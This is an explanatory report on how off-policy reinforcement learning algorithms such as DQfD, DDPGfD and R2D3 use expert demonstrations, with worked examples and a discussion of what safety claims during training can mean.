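# Mixing expert demonstrations into off-policy reinforcement learning, and what makes it safe

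## What is off-policy learning, and where can an expert help?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and controllers that make simulated robots walk, grasp and drive. On real equipment, an untrained controller can wreck a robot arm or a car long before it becomes competent. Often, though, a human operator, a hand-built control program or a policy left over from earlier training can already do the job tolerably well. This source of trusted behaviour is called the expert, and the program in training is called the learner.

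Off-policy algorithms are well suited to combining expert demonstrations with reinforcement learning because they can train on actions the learner did not choose. An expert can supply recorded data or take control while the learner trains, and these two roles have quite different consequences for safety.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that specifies the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

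Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a small example with two states, A and B, and two actions, "move" and "stay". Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Moving from B reaches A with probability 0.6. Staying in B earns a reward of 1 each time and everything else earns 0, so the sensible plan is to get to B and stay there.

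A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The Q-function of the best possible policy is usually written $Q^*$. In Santana's example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in B has a value of exactly 10, and moving from A has a value of about 8.8, which is lower because the move may fail and the reward comes later. To act optimally, a learner that has $Q^*$ only has to take the action with the highest value in each state, which is called acting greedily.

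### Why it does not matter who chose the action

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. Each piece of experience is a transition $(s, a, r, s')$: a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. From it the algorithm forms a one-step target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b),$$

and shifts the old estimate part of the way towards it, by a fraction $\alpha$ called the learning rate:

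$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

Suppose a learner in Santana's two-state world has the estimates $Q(A, \text{move}) = 4$, $Q(B, \text{stay}) = 8$ and $Q(B, \text{move}) = 6$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It then receives a transition from A to B with the action "move" and a reward of 0. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, and the new estimate of $Q(A, \text{move})$ is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 7.2 = 5.6$, which is closer to the true value of 8.8.

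The calculation doesn't depend on who chose "move". The environment produces the reward and the next state with the same probabilities whether the choice came from a human expert, the learner or a coin toss. The remaining term, the maximum over $Q(B, \cdot)$, comes from the learner's own estimates. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of acting greedily from data generated by another policy, called the behaviour policy.

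An on-policy algorithm lacks this freedom. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) compares Q-learning with SARSA, an on-policy method that differs in one term. Q-learning uses the maximum value over next actions, while SARSA uses the value of the next action that the behaviour policy takes. If the agent then chooses "stay" in B, the SARSA target in the example is again 7.2. If it chooses "move", the target falls to $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ and the new estimate is 4.7. Having an expert choose the actions would therefore change what SARSA learns about the same first action, because SARSA estimates the value of whichever policy is choosing them.

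That dependence is useful for safety. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which the better of two actions depends on how much the agent explores. Without exploration, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, and the order reverses because the first action leads to a state where a random choice greatly reduces the return. SARSA's values include the effect of such choices, while Q-learning's values describe a greedy policy that never explores. Q-learning can therefore choose a route beside a hazard even though its own exploration will sometimes take it into the hazard.

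Q-learning's independence from who is acting has two limits. First, whoever acts determines which state-action pairs appear in the data, and the proof that Q-learning converges requires every action to occur infinitely often in every state. If an expert always stays in B, the data never include a move from B, and the learner's estimate for that action keeps its initial value. Second, when the target adds up the rewards of several steps, the later rewards depend on who was acting, so the argument above no longer holds without a correction.

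### The replay buffer and DQN

Old transitions stay valid for Q-learning, so an algorithm can store them in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits the idea to Lin (1992). Replay became standard with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on seven Atari video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

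DQN replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, since a table with one row for every possible screen image would be hopelessly large. The network takes the last four frames as input and gives one output per action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks the action with the highest output or, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, a random one.
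2. It stores the resulting transition in the buffer.
3. It draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes the one-step target $y$ for each.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and its present estimate $Q(s,a)$.

Mnih and colleagues started $\varepsilon$ at 1, so that early play was entirely random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. Their buffer held the most recent million frames. They replayed old data because each transition can then contribute to many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and averaging over many past policies damps a feedback loop in which the current policy determines the data it will learn from next. They note that replay requires off-policy learning, because the network's weights have changed since it selected the stored actions. DQN outperformed all earlier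 methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) notes that widely used on-policy algorithms such as PPO and TRPO need fresh samples for every gradient step. Expert recordings are therefore of little direct use to them, whereas an off-policy algorithm can load the recordings into its replay buffer and train on them unchanged.

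### DDPG and continuous actions

DQN finds the maximum value over actions by comparing its outputs, which works for 18 joystick positions but not for continuous actions such as steering angles or motor torques. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that dividing continuous actions into steps can produce too many combinations. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has $3^7 = 2187$ possible actions, and fine control needs many more settings per joint.

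Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), uses a second network instead. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates values as before, but takes the action as an input. The actor $\mu(s)$ outputs a single action for each state and stands in for the maximum, so that the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s')).$$

The primes on $Q$ and $\mu$ mark the target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the two networks. Without them, each update of the critic would also shift the target it is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks went very badly in many of their environments.

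The actor learns through the critic. For a state drawn from the buffer, the actor proposes an action, and the critic's slope at that action shows which small change would raise the estimated value. The chain rule of calculus converts this slope into a change of the actor's weights:

$$\nabla_{\phi} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\; \nabla_{\phi}\, \mu_{\phi}(s)\right],$$

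where $\phi$ stands for those weights and $J$ for the expected return. With one set of hyperparameters, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks, among them balancing a pole, walking and driving a car.

DDPG is off-policy in the same sense as Q-learning, although it estimates the value of its own actor's actions instead of taking a maximum over actions. Given $s$ and $a$, the reward and next state depend only on the environment. Lillicrap and colleagues could therefore design exploration separately from learning, and they added random noise to the actor's output. The equations would not change if an expert supplied the action on some steps.

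The weak point in the actor's update is that it uses the critic's value for the actor's own proposed action, which may resemble nothing in the buffer. The critic can be badly wrong about actions for which it has no data, and these errors do not cancel out, because the actor moves towards whatever the critic overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under some basic assumptions that the update leads to overestimated values. They also compared DDPG's estimates with the returns its policy earned on two simulated walking tasks, and found a clear upward bias. They warn that the accumulated error can give a high value to arbitrarily bad states. Overestimation is therefore the main risk for any method that uses the critic to decide whether an action is safe.

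Two algorithms from 2018 improve on DDPG and serve as a base for later work. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the target action so that similar actions get similar values. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), from Haarnoja and colleagues, trains an actor that samples actions from a learned distribution and maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random those actions are. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses TD3 as a starting point for new methods.

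### Two forms of expert help

The simpler form of help is a set of recorded demonstrations, which are transitions in which the expert chose the action. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) proposed an early version for deep networks in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. Their method, human experience replay, trains the learner on recorded human play. They also started training episodes from positions that human players had reached in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which random exploration hardly ever finds a reward. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) later built expert data into DQN more thoroughly.

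Off-policy learning uses expert demonstrations differently from imitation learning, where the learner has no reward signal and tries to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, the basic imitation method, fits a policy to the expert's actions and cannot distinguish good actions from mediocre ones. An off-policy algorithm also uses the reward and next state in each demonstration, so it can find actions with higher value than the expert's and outperform the expert.

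The more demanding form is an expert who remains available during training. A learner may merely query this expert, asking what it would do in the present state. DAgger, the interactive extension of behavioural cloning that Santana describes, collects expert labels in this way. Or the expert may act. A switching rule then decides at each step whose action the system executes, and the behaviour policy becomes a mixture:

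$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the expert's action} & \text{if the rule gives the expert control in } s_t,\\ \text{the learner's action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The resulting transitions can all go into the buffer, so an expert who acts also produces demonstrations in situations created by the learner's own actions.

Demonstrations in the buffer affect safety only through the learner's estimates, because the learner still picks every action that the system executes. An expert with control can replace a dangerous action before it happens, provided that the state is still recoverable, meaning that the expert can still avoid failure from there. This expert has to be present and attentive throughout training, whereas an expert who provides demonstrations is needed only once, to record them. Constant supervision is easy for a control program but very demanding for a person.

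### What a claim of safety can mean

In this report, a failure means the system enters any state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision or a fall. Papers on this subject call their methods safe on very different grounds. Their claims fall into four kinds, ordered here from strongest to weakest.

1. No failure ever happens, under stated assumptions. These may include an accurate model of the system, a limit on outside disturbances, and an expert that can always recover from certain states.
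2. The probability of failure stays below a stated level $\delta$, for instance 1%, over a stated period.
3. The expected number of failures stays below a stated bound. If $N$ is the number of failures in training, the claim is $\mathbb{E}[N] \le B$.
4. The experiments showed few failures.

The period a safety guarantee covers matters as much as the failure level it allows. If a method keeps the probability of failure at 0.1% per episode, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent episodes is about 63%. Other guarantees bound the expected number of failures, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. The probability of any failure is never greater than $\mathbb{E}[N]$, so a bound of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%. A bound of 20 doesn't rule out certain failure, though it may still be useful if each failure does little harm.

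Counting failures in an experiment gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to. A system that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. Counts from training are weaker still, because the learner changes between episodes and a clean record comes from policies that no longer exist. A proof avoids this problem but depends on its assumptions. If the model of the system is wrong or the expert cannot recover, even the strongest kind of claim gives no protection. In that case, a careful experiment on the real machine may be better evidence than a theorem about an idealised one.

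Any of the four claims can refer to safety during training or to the safety of the finished learner. Training-time safety concerns what the system executes while learning, including exploration and any action by the expert. The safety of the finished learner concerns its policy acting alone afterwards. Lillicrap and colleagues, for example, periodically tested DDPG with the exploration noise switched off, so their scores measure the learner's own policy and exclude any crashes the noisy version had during training. In simulation, those crashes do no physical damage. With an expert at the controls, training can be safer than the finished learner. If a safety driver takes the wheel before every bad turn, the car may finish training undamaged with a learner that would still make those turns.

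## How does expert data enter the replay buffer of DQN?

Because Q-learning does not depend on who chose an action, an expert's recordings can go straight into DQN's replay buffer. Replay Buffer Spiking, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016, only fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start, and the learner's own transitions later overwrite them. But a few thousand recordings cover a small part of the state space and usually show one action per state. The network's values for all the other actions start out arbitrary, and nothing in the recordings corrects them.

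Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations* with an algorithm called DQfD, first circulated in 2017. They intended it for systems such as data centres and vehicles, which often lack an accurate simulator but have plenty of data from an earlier controller. A learner on such a system has to perform well from its first action.

### Pre-training, then a mixed buffer

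DQfD works in two phases, the first without any contact with the environment:

1. Load the demonstrations into the buffer and give the network random weights.
2. Make 750,000 updates on batches drawn from the demonstrations alone.
3. Let the learner act. It takes the action with the highest Q-value or, with probability 0.01, a random one.
4. Store the new transition. If the buffer is full, overwrite the learner's oldest transition, but never a demonstration.
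5. Train on a batch drawn from the whole buffer, then return to step 3.

The expert never takes control in either phase.

### The four parts of the loss

Both phases use the same loss, which is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 10^{-5}$. They set $\lambda_2$ to 0 for the learner's own transitions, because these contain no expert action to imitate.

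**The one-step term** $J_{DQ}$ is the squared error of DQN with a refinement called double Q-learning. The current network, with weights $\theta$, picks the best next action, and the target network, with weights $\theta'$, supplies its value:

$$J_{DQ} = \left(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{\max}; \theta') - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2, \qquad a^{\max} = \arg\max_{b} Q(s', b; \theta).$$

Using one network to select the action and another to evaluate it reduces the upward bias that arises when a single network does both. The algorithm refreshes the target network every 10,000 steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Without this loss term and its multi-step version, the network could still learn to copy the expert, but its outputs would not predict returns, so reinforcement learning would have no sound values to improve on once the learner started acting.

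**The n-step term** $J_n$ uses a target that adds up ten rewards before it relies on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10} \max_a Q(s_{t+10}, a).$$

With one-step targets, the effect of a reward moves back through a recording one state at a time. The ten-step target carries it back ten states in a single update, which helps when there are few recordings. As with any multi-step target, the later rewards depend on who was acting. If the expert played badly after the first step, the target will on average be too low, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

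**The large-margin term** $J_E$ deals with the actions that the expert never took:

$$J_E = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only if the expert's action leads all the others by at least 0.8. Suppose that a state has three actions and the expert chose the first:

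| Action | Q-value | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (the expert's) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The largest sum is 3.3, so the loss is $3.3 - 2.0 = 1.3$. Its gradient is $-1$ for the first Q-value, $+1$ for the second and 0 for the third. Gradient descent raises the first value and lowers the second by equal amounts. It does not change the third because that value is already more than 0.8 below the expert's. If the values could move independently, they would stop at 2.65, 1.85 and 1.0. In a network they share weights, so an update for one action also shifts the others somewhat.

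Without the margin term, the 2.5 for the second action in this example is left over from the random starting weights, and the demonstrations contain nothing to correct it. When the algorithm updates the preceding state, it takes the maximum value, 2.5, and computes a target of $0.99 \times 2.5 = 2.475$ (with no reward on the way), whereas the expert's action would have given 1.98. The error then spreads to earlier states in the recordings. Hester and colleagues consider the margin term critical for pre-training to have any effect.

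The margin term applies to the demonstrations throughout training, even where the expert made a mistake. If the learner's own experience shows that another action is much better than the expert's, the one-step and n-step terms can still outweigh the margin term, because their squared-error gradients grow with the error while the margin term's gradient has a constant size. If the other action is only slightly better, the learner may continue to prefer the expert's.

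**The weight penalty** $J_{L2}$ adds up the squares of the network's weights and biases, which discourages the network from fitting the small set of recordings too closely. This general argument is the only support for the penalty, because Hester and colleagues removed only the n-step and margin terms in their ablations (test runs with one component taken out).

### How prioritised replay sets the ratio

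Once the learner is acting, its own data soon outnumber the demonstrations. DQfD controls the balance through prioritised replay, which draws some transitions more often than others. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between target and estimate when the algorithm last used the transition. A large error marks a transition from which the network probably still has something to learn. An exponent of $\alpha = 0$ would give uniform sampling, and DQfD uses 0.4. As *Prioritized Experience Replay* explains, always replaying the transition with the largest error would concentrate training on a small part of the buffer and make it sensitive to noisy rewards. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that the algorithm can still revisit a transition whose error has fallen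 to zero.

DQfD favors demonstrations by setting this constant to 1.0 for them and 0.001 for the learner's own transitions. If a demonstration and one of the learner's own transitions both have zero error, the algorithm draws the demonstration $1000^{0.4} \approx 16$ times as often. If both errors are 0.5, it draws the demonstration only about 1.6 times as often.

These factors determine the expert's share of a batch. In a buffer of a million transitions, 20,000 of them demonstrations, uniform sampling would make 2% of each batch expert data. If every transition has an error of 0.5, the share is about 3%, and if every error is zero, it is about 24%. The share therefore changes automatically during training, although the two constants that govern it are set by hand. In Hester and colleagues' experiments, it became nearly constant in most games but kept rising in Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge,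 two of the hardest to explore. They suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the learner reached new screens.

The expert's share of the batches overstates its influence, however. Prioritised replay multiplies each update by a weight,

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer, to correct for the uneven sampling. DQfD raises $\beta$ from 0.6 to 1 during training. At $\beta = 1$ the weight cancels the extra draws, so that a demonstration drawn 16 times as often has one-sixteenth of the effect each time. Late in training, the bonus mainly replaces a few large updates with many small ones. The same sampling formula is the starting point of *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the training of language and vision-language models.

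### Results on 42 Atari games

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. A human played each game three to twelve times, yielding 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. The researchers compared DQfD with two alternatives, averaging four runs of each. One was pure imitation, a network trained to predict the human's actions. The other was a strong version of DQN that used no demonstrations but had prioritised replay, double Q-learning, n-step returns and the same network design as DQfD.

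DQN normally clips every reward to at most 1, so in Private Eye it treats rewards of 10 and 25,000 as equal, while a human player prefers the larger one. All three algorithms instead used $\text{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns these rewards into about 2.4 and 10.1.

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the baseline in 41 of the 42 games. On average, the baseline needed 83 million steps to catch up. The early lead is expected, since the baseline began with a random network and DQfD had already made 750,000 updates on human play. It is still the most important result for the intended use, because a real machine may never run for 83 million steps.

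DQfD scored higher than the best human demonstration in only 14 games, a third of the total, and higher than the worst in 29. Pure imitation scored below the human in every game, so the rewards allowed DQfD to surpass its expert in those 14 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the best demonstration scored 34,900 and DQfD about 4,600.

DQfD's advantage over the baseline is much less general in the long run than it is early on. Hester and colleagues list each method's best average score over any three million steps, and the baseline's is higher in 22 of the 42 games. DQfD's largest gains came in games where random exploration rarely finds a reward. It scored about 42,500 in Private Eye against the baseline's 154, and in Montezuma's Revenge the baseline scored almost nothing. But in Video Pinball, the baseline reached about 101,000 and DQfD 19,000.

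The ablations cover two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin term, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the n-step term hurt the initial scores nearly as much. Hester and colleagues also ran three earlier methods on the same recordings, adding prioritised replay and n-step returns to each to make the comparison fair. Replay Buffer Spiking and Hosu and Rebedea's human experience replay did far worse than DQfD, and neither has a supervised term. Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories, which uses a different supervised term, came closer to DQfD's performance.

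This is good evidence that a supervised term helps, but it comes from two games in which DQfD had set records. It is weaker evidence for the rule that demonstrations must never leave the buffer. Replay Buffer Spiking breaks that rule, but it also lacks the margin term and pre-training, and any of these three differences could explain its poor scores.

### How much expert data should a batch contain?

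*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used DQfD to train an agent whose reward came from human judgements, and *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) applied DQfD's losses to tasks divided into subtasks. The two DQfD successors most informative about mixing replaced the priority bonus with a fixed share of expert data.

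*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) combines DQfD with a system in which 128 copies of the learner play in parallel. The resulting algorithm, Ape-X DQfD, has no pre-training phase. It keeps the demonstrations in a separate buffer, draws 25% of every batch from it, and applies the margin term only to the expert's best episode. It also adds two new techniques to keep training stable with large rewards and long time horizons. It beat an average human in 39 of the same 42 games, or 40 with a larger network, and was the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

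Removing the demonstrations severely reduced Ape-X DQfD's scores in games with sparse rewards. In games that are easy to explore, such as Seaquest, the expert data either didn't help or did harm. Ape-X DQN, a related system, also did well in many games without demonstrations. It scored at least as well as the original DQfD in 35 of the 42 games, and at least as well as Ape-X DQfD with the standard network in 28, although it had 360 parallel copies to Ape-X DQfD's 128. When a learner can play that much, demonstrations help mainly by leading it to rewards it would otherwise never find.

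Removing only the margin term made no significant difference to Ape-X DQfD, though it did to DQfD. Pohlen and colleagues attribute this to applying the term to only a single episode. The lack of pre-training probably also contributes. An agent that acts from the start can try the actions it overrates and lower its estimates of them, which is impossible when it learns only from recordings.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, measured the effect of the expert's share directly. Their algorithm, R2D3, adds a network with memory and has no margin term. They tested it on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, such as finding a stick, knocking a ball off a pedestal and using the ball to open a door. The objects and their colours or positions change in every episode, so copying a recorded sequence of actions doesn't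 work. With 100 human demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks. The same system without demonstrations learned none, and neither did behavioural cloning or a version without memory. (They call this last version DQfD, but it is closer to R2D3 than to the original.)

Gulcehre and colleagues then trained 120 learners on the six solvable tasks, using four shares of expert data. Smaller shares consistently did better, and in four tasks the best was 1/256. At a batch size of 32, that is one demonstration sequence in every eight batches. They suspect that larger shares make the learner overfit to the demonstrations. The small share still had a visible effect on exploration. Long before R2D3 could solve a task, it was picking up the stick and pushing the blocks, while the learner without demonstrations wandered at random.

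The 25% and 1/256 shares come from very different tasks and lengths of training, so neither is a general recommendation. Methods for continuous actions mix the data differently, and some draw half of each batch from demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience.

### The quality of the expert data

One of the two tasks that R2D3 failed to learn had poor demonstrations, in which the humans succeeded only 54% of the time. When Gulcehre and colleagues added 30 more recordings, every run solved the task. It is unclear whether the improvement came from better demonstrations or from having more of them.

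Abououf, Bhatti and Ahmed (2025), in *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control*, trained a DDQN (DQN with double Q-learning) to control a simulated hybrid tractor. At each step, the controller uses the power demand and the battery's charge to choose one of 1,600 levels of battery power, and the engine supplies the rest. Before training, the researchers filled about a quarter of the 200,000-transition replay buffer with solutions from dynamic programming, which computes the best plan when the whole work cycle is known in advance. These solutions minimised fuel use, but the learner's reward favoured efficient engine operation, so the researchers recalculated the reward of every stored transition.

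Training took about 37,000 episodes to converge when the buffer started empty, and 25,000, about a third fewer, when it started with the dynamic-programming data. A second expert was a crude rule that runs the engine when demand exceeds 110 kW and the battery otherwise. Training took 32,000 episodes when a mixture of the two sources filled about half the buffer. With the rule's data alone it took 40,000, which was slower than training without expert data.

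The final controllers in the first three cases were almost identical, using 1.75 or 1.76 gallons of fuel compared with 1.70 for the dynamic-programming solution. Abououf and colleagues conclude that the quality of the expert data affects the speed of learning but not its result. This fits the theory, since a transition from a poor expert still correctly records how the environment responds. A margin term, however, would teach the learner to prefer the poor expert's actions.

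Part of the one-third saving may come from less random exploration rather than the expert data, because the runs with dynamic-programming data began with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, while the learner with the empty buffer began with entirely random actions. Comparing the two seeded runs avoids this problem, but their expert data differed in amount as well as quality.

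## How is expert data mixed in when actions are continuous?

Like DQN, DDPG can load expert demonstrations into its replay buffer, because its critic can learn from actions that its actor did not choose. DQfD's margin term is harder to carry over because it compares the expert's action with every alternative, and a continuous action such as a steering angle or motor torque has infinitely many.

DQfD's margin loss contains a maximum over all actions, so with continuous actions each demonstration in each batch would need its own search for the highest value. Even with a perfect search, the loss would not work. It requires the expert's action to be valued at least 0.8 above every other action, but a network's output changes continuously with its input, so actions very close to the expert's have almost the same value. Because the full margin is added to those actions too, the loss can never fall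 below 0.8. Training would keep sharpening the critic into a spike at the expert's action, which would give little guidance to DDPG's actor, since the actor follows the critic's slope. A margin that grew with distance from the expert's action would prevent the spike, but the search would still be needed.

Researchers have therefore either dropped the supervised term and used demonstrations only as data, or applied an imitation loss to the actor instead. The actor outputs a single action, so squared distance is enough to compare it with the expert's action.

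### DDPG from Demonstrations

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, dropped the supervised term. Their algorithm, DDPGfD, loads the demonstrations into the buffer before training and never deletes any transition, whether the expert's or the learner's. It draws transition $i$ with a probability proportional to $p_i^{0.3}$, where

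$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda_3 \left|\nabla_a Q(s_i, a_i)\right|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D.$$

The error $\delta_i$ and the small constant $\epsilon$ have the same purpose as in DQfD, and $\epsilon_D$ is a bonus that only demonstrations receive. The gradient term, which is new, measures how steeply the critic's estimate changes with the action. Where the slope is steep, the actor can probably still improve. If two transitions both have an error of 0.1 but have slopes of 0 and 1, and $\lambda_3 = 1$, their priorities are 0.01 and 1.01, ignoring the constants. The algorithm therefore draws the second about $101^{0.3} \approx 4$ times as often.

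DDPGfD also applies importance weights, which correct for uneven sampling, at full strength ($\beta = 1$) from the start of training, whereas DQfD reaches full strength only at the end. DDPGfD's priorities therefore never give the expert's data more total influence than uniform sampling would.

The critic's loss combines one-step and n-step targets with a weight penalty:

$$L_{critic} = L_1 + \lambda_1 L_n + \lambda_2 L_{reg}.$$

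To compute n-step targets, the algorithm also stores each run of $n$ steps in the buffer as its own entry. These targets help most with demonstrations like the ones in this work, which typically lasted 25 steps and earned a reward only on the last one.

Finally, DDPGfD makes 40 updates for every step in the environment. With one update per step, each transition would be used about as many times as the batch size. Robot time costs more than computation, so DDPGfD uses extra updates to learn more from the same data. But the buffer may then stop resembling what the current policy would experience, which can lead to wrong values in unvisited states. Vecerik and colleagues found they could make up to 20 updates per step before each update became less effective, and chose 40 as a compromise between data efficiency and stability.

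### Insertion experiments in simulation and on a robot

Vecerik and colleagues tested DDPGfD on a seven-joint Sawyer arm that had to insert an object into a socket. The four simulated tasks used a rigid peg, a computer hard drive, a two-pronged plastic clip and a cable modelled as a chain of 20 links. The sparse reward was 10 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward rose as the plug approached the opening and then moved into the socket. Shaped rewards take careful tuning. In early trials with a simple distance reward, DDPG pushed the plug against the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening.

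For each task, a person guided a real arm by the wrist through 100 demonstrations while the simulated arm copied its joint positions. These took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. The DDPG baseline used the same prioritised replay, n-step targets and weight penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations fairly well.

DDPGfD outperformed DDPG on all four tasks, even when DDPG had the shaped reward, and it learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. It usually inserted the object in a quarter to half of the steps the human took. Supervised imitation of the same demonstrations did poorly on every task. On the clip task, a single demonstration was enough for DDPGfD to learn from the sparse reward, and the benefit of adding more levelled off between 50 and 100.

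On a physical Sawyer arm, DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned clip insertion faster than DDPG with the shaped reward. This evidence is much thinner, because the published curves come from two runs. The physical protection came from a separate controller rather than from the demonstrations. The learner chose a velocity five times a second, and the controller adjusted it 1,000 times a second according to the forces on the arm and limited the arm's acceleration.

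### Imitation in the actor, and the Q-filter

Behavioural cloning can enter the actor's loss as the squared distance between the actor's output and the expert's recorded action. Applied everywhere, this term also pulls the learner towards the expert's mistakes. Nair, McGrew and colleagues, in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018, first circulated in 2017), added a test called the Q-filter to a DDPG-based method for robot manipulation. It keeps the imitation term only where the critic's estimate is higher for the expert's action than for the learner's:

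$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \left\|\mu(s_i) - a_i\right\|^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \mu(s_i))\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not.

For example, suppose a car's steering command lies between $-1$ and 1. In one recorded state, the expert steered 0.2 and the actor would steer 0.6. The critic's estimate is 5.0 for the expert's action and 4.2 for the actor's, so the filter accepts the demonstration. The loss is $(0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.16$. Its gradient with respect to the actor's steering command is 0.8, so gradient descent moves the command down towards 0.2.

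In another state, the expert again steered 0.2 and the actor would steer 0.1, but the critic estimates 5.0 for the expert's action and 5.3 for the actor's, so the filter rejects the demonstration. The imitation loss is then zero, and only the critic's slope moves the actor.

The filter stops the expert from holding back a better learner if 5.3 is accurate, but it removes the correction in a state that needs it if 5.3 is an overestimate. An overestimate is the greater concern because the critic has trained on the expert's action in that state but may have no data on the learner's. The filter is also unreliable early in training, when the critic's estimates still depend largely on its random starting weights.

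### The drop after imitation

An actor trained by behavioural cloning may perform well from the start, but cloning leaves the critic untrained. When reinforcement learning begins, gradients from an almost random critic update the actor, which can quickly lose what it learned from the expert.

*Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) introduced Cycle-of-Learning, which pre-trains the actor and critic together on the demonstrations. Its loss adds an imitation term to the usual actor and critic terms. After pre-training, the method keeps the same loss and draws 25% of each batch from the expert's buffer and 75% from the learner's, so the objective does not change abruptly when the learner starts to act.

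In a simulated lunar lander, Cycle-of-Learning started at or above the level of behavioural cloning and improved from there. It was also the only method to produce a usable policy for landing a simulated quadrotor in wind, with a 65% chance of a gust at each time step and a reward only at the end. DDPGfD did badly with the lander's dense reward, which Goecks and colleagues attribute to its n-step term. That is plausible, since n-step targets are sensitive to which policy chose the actions. But their DDPGfD also lacked the imitation term and used prioritised replay instead of a fixed share of expert data, so these differences could also explain the result.

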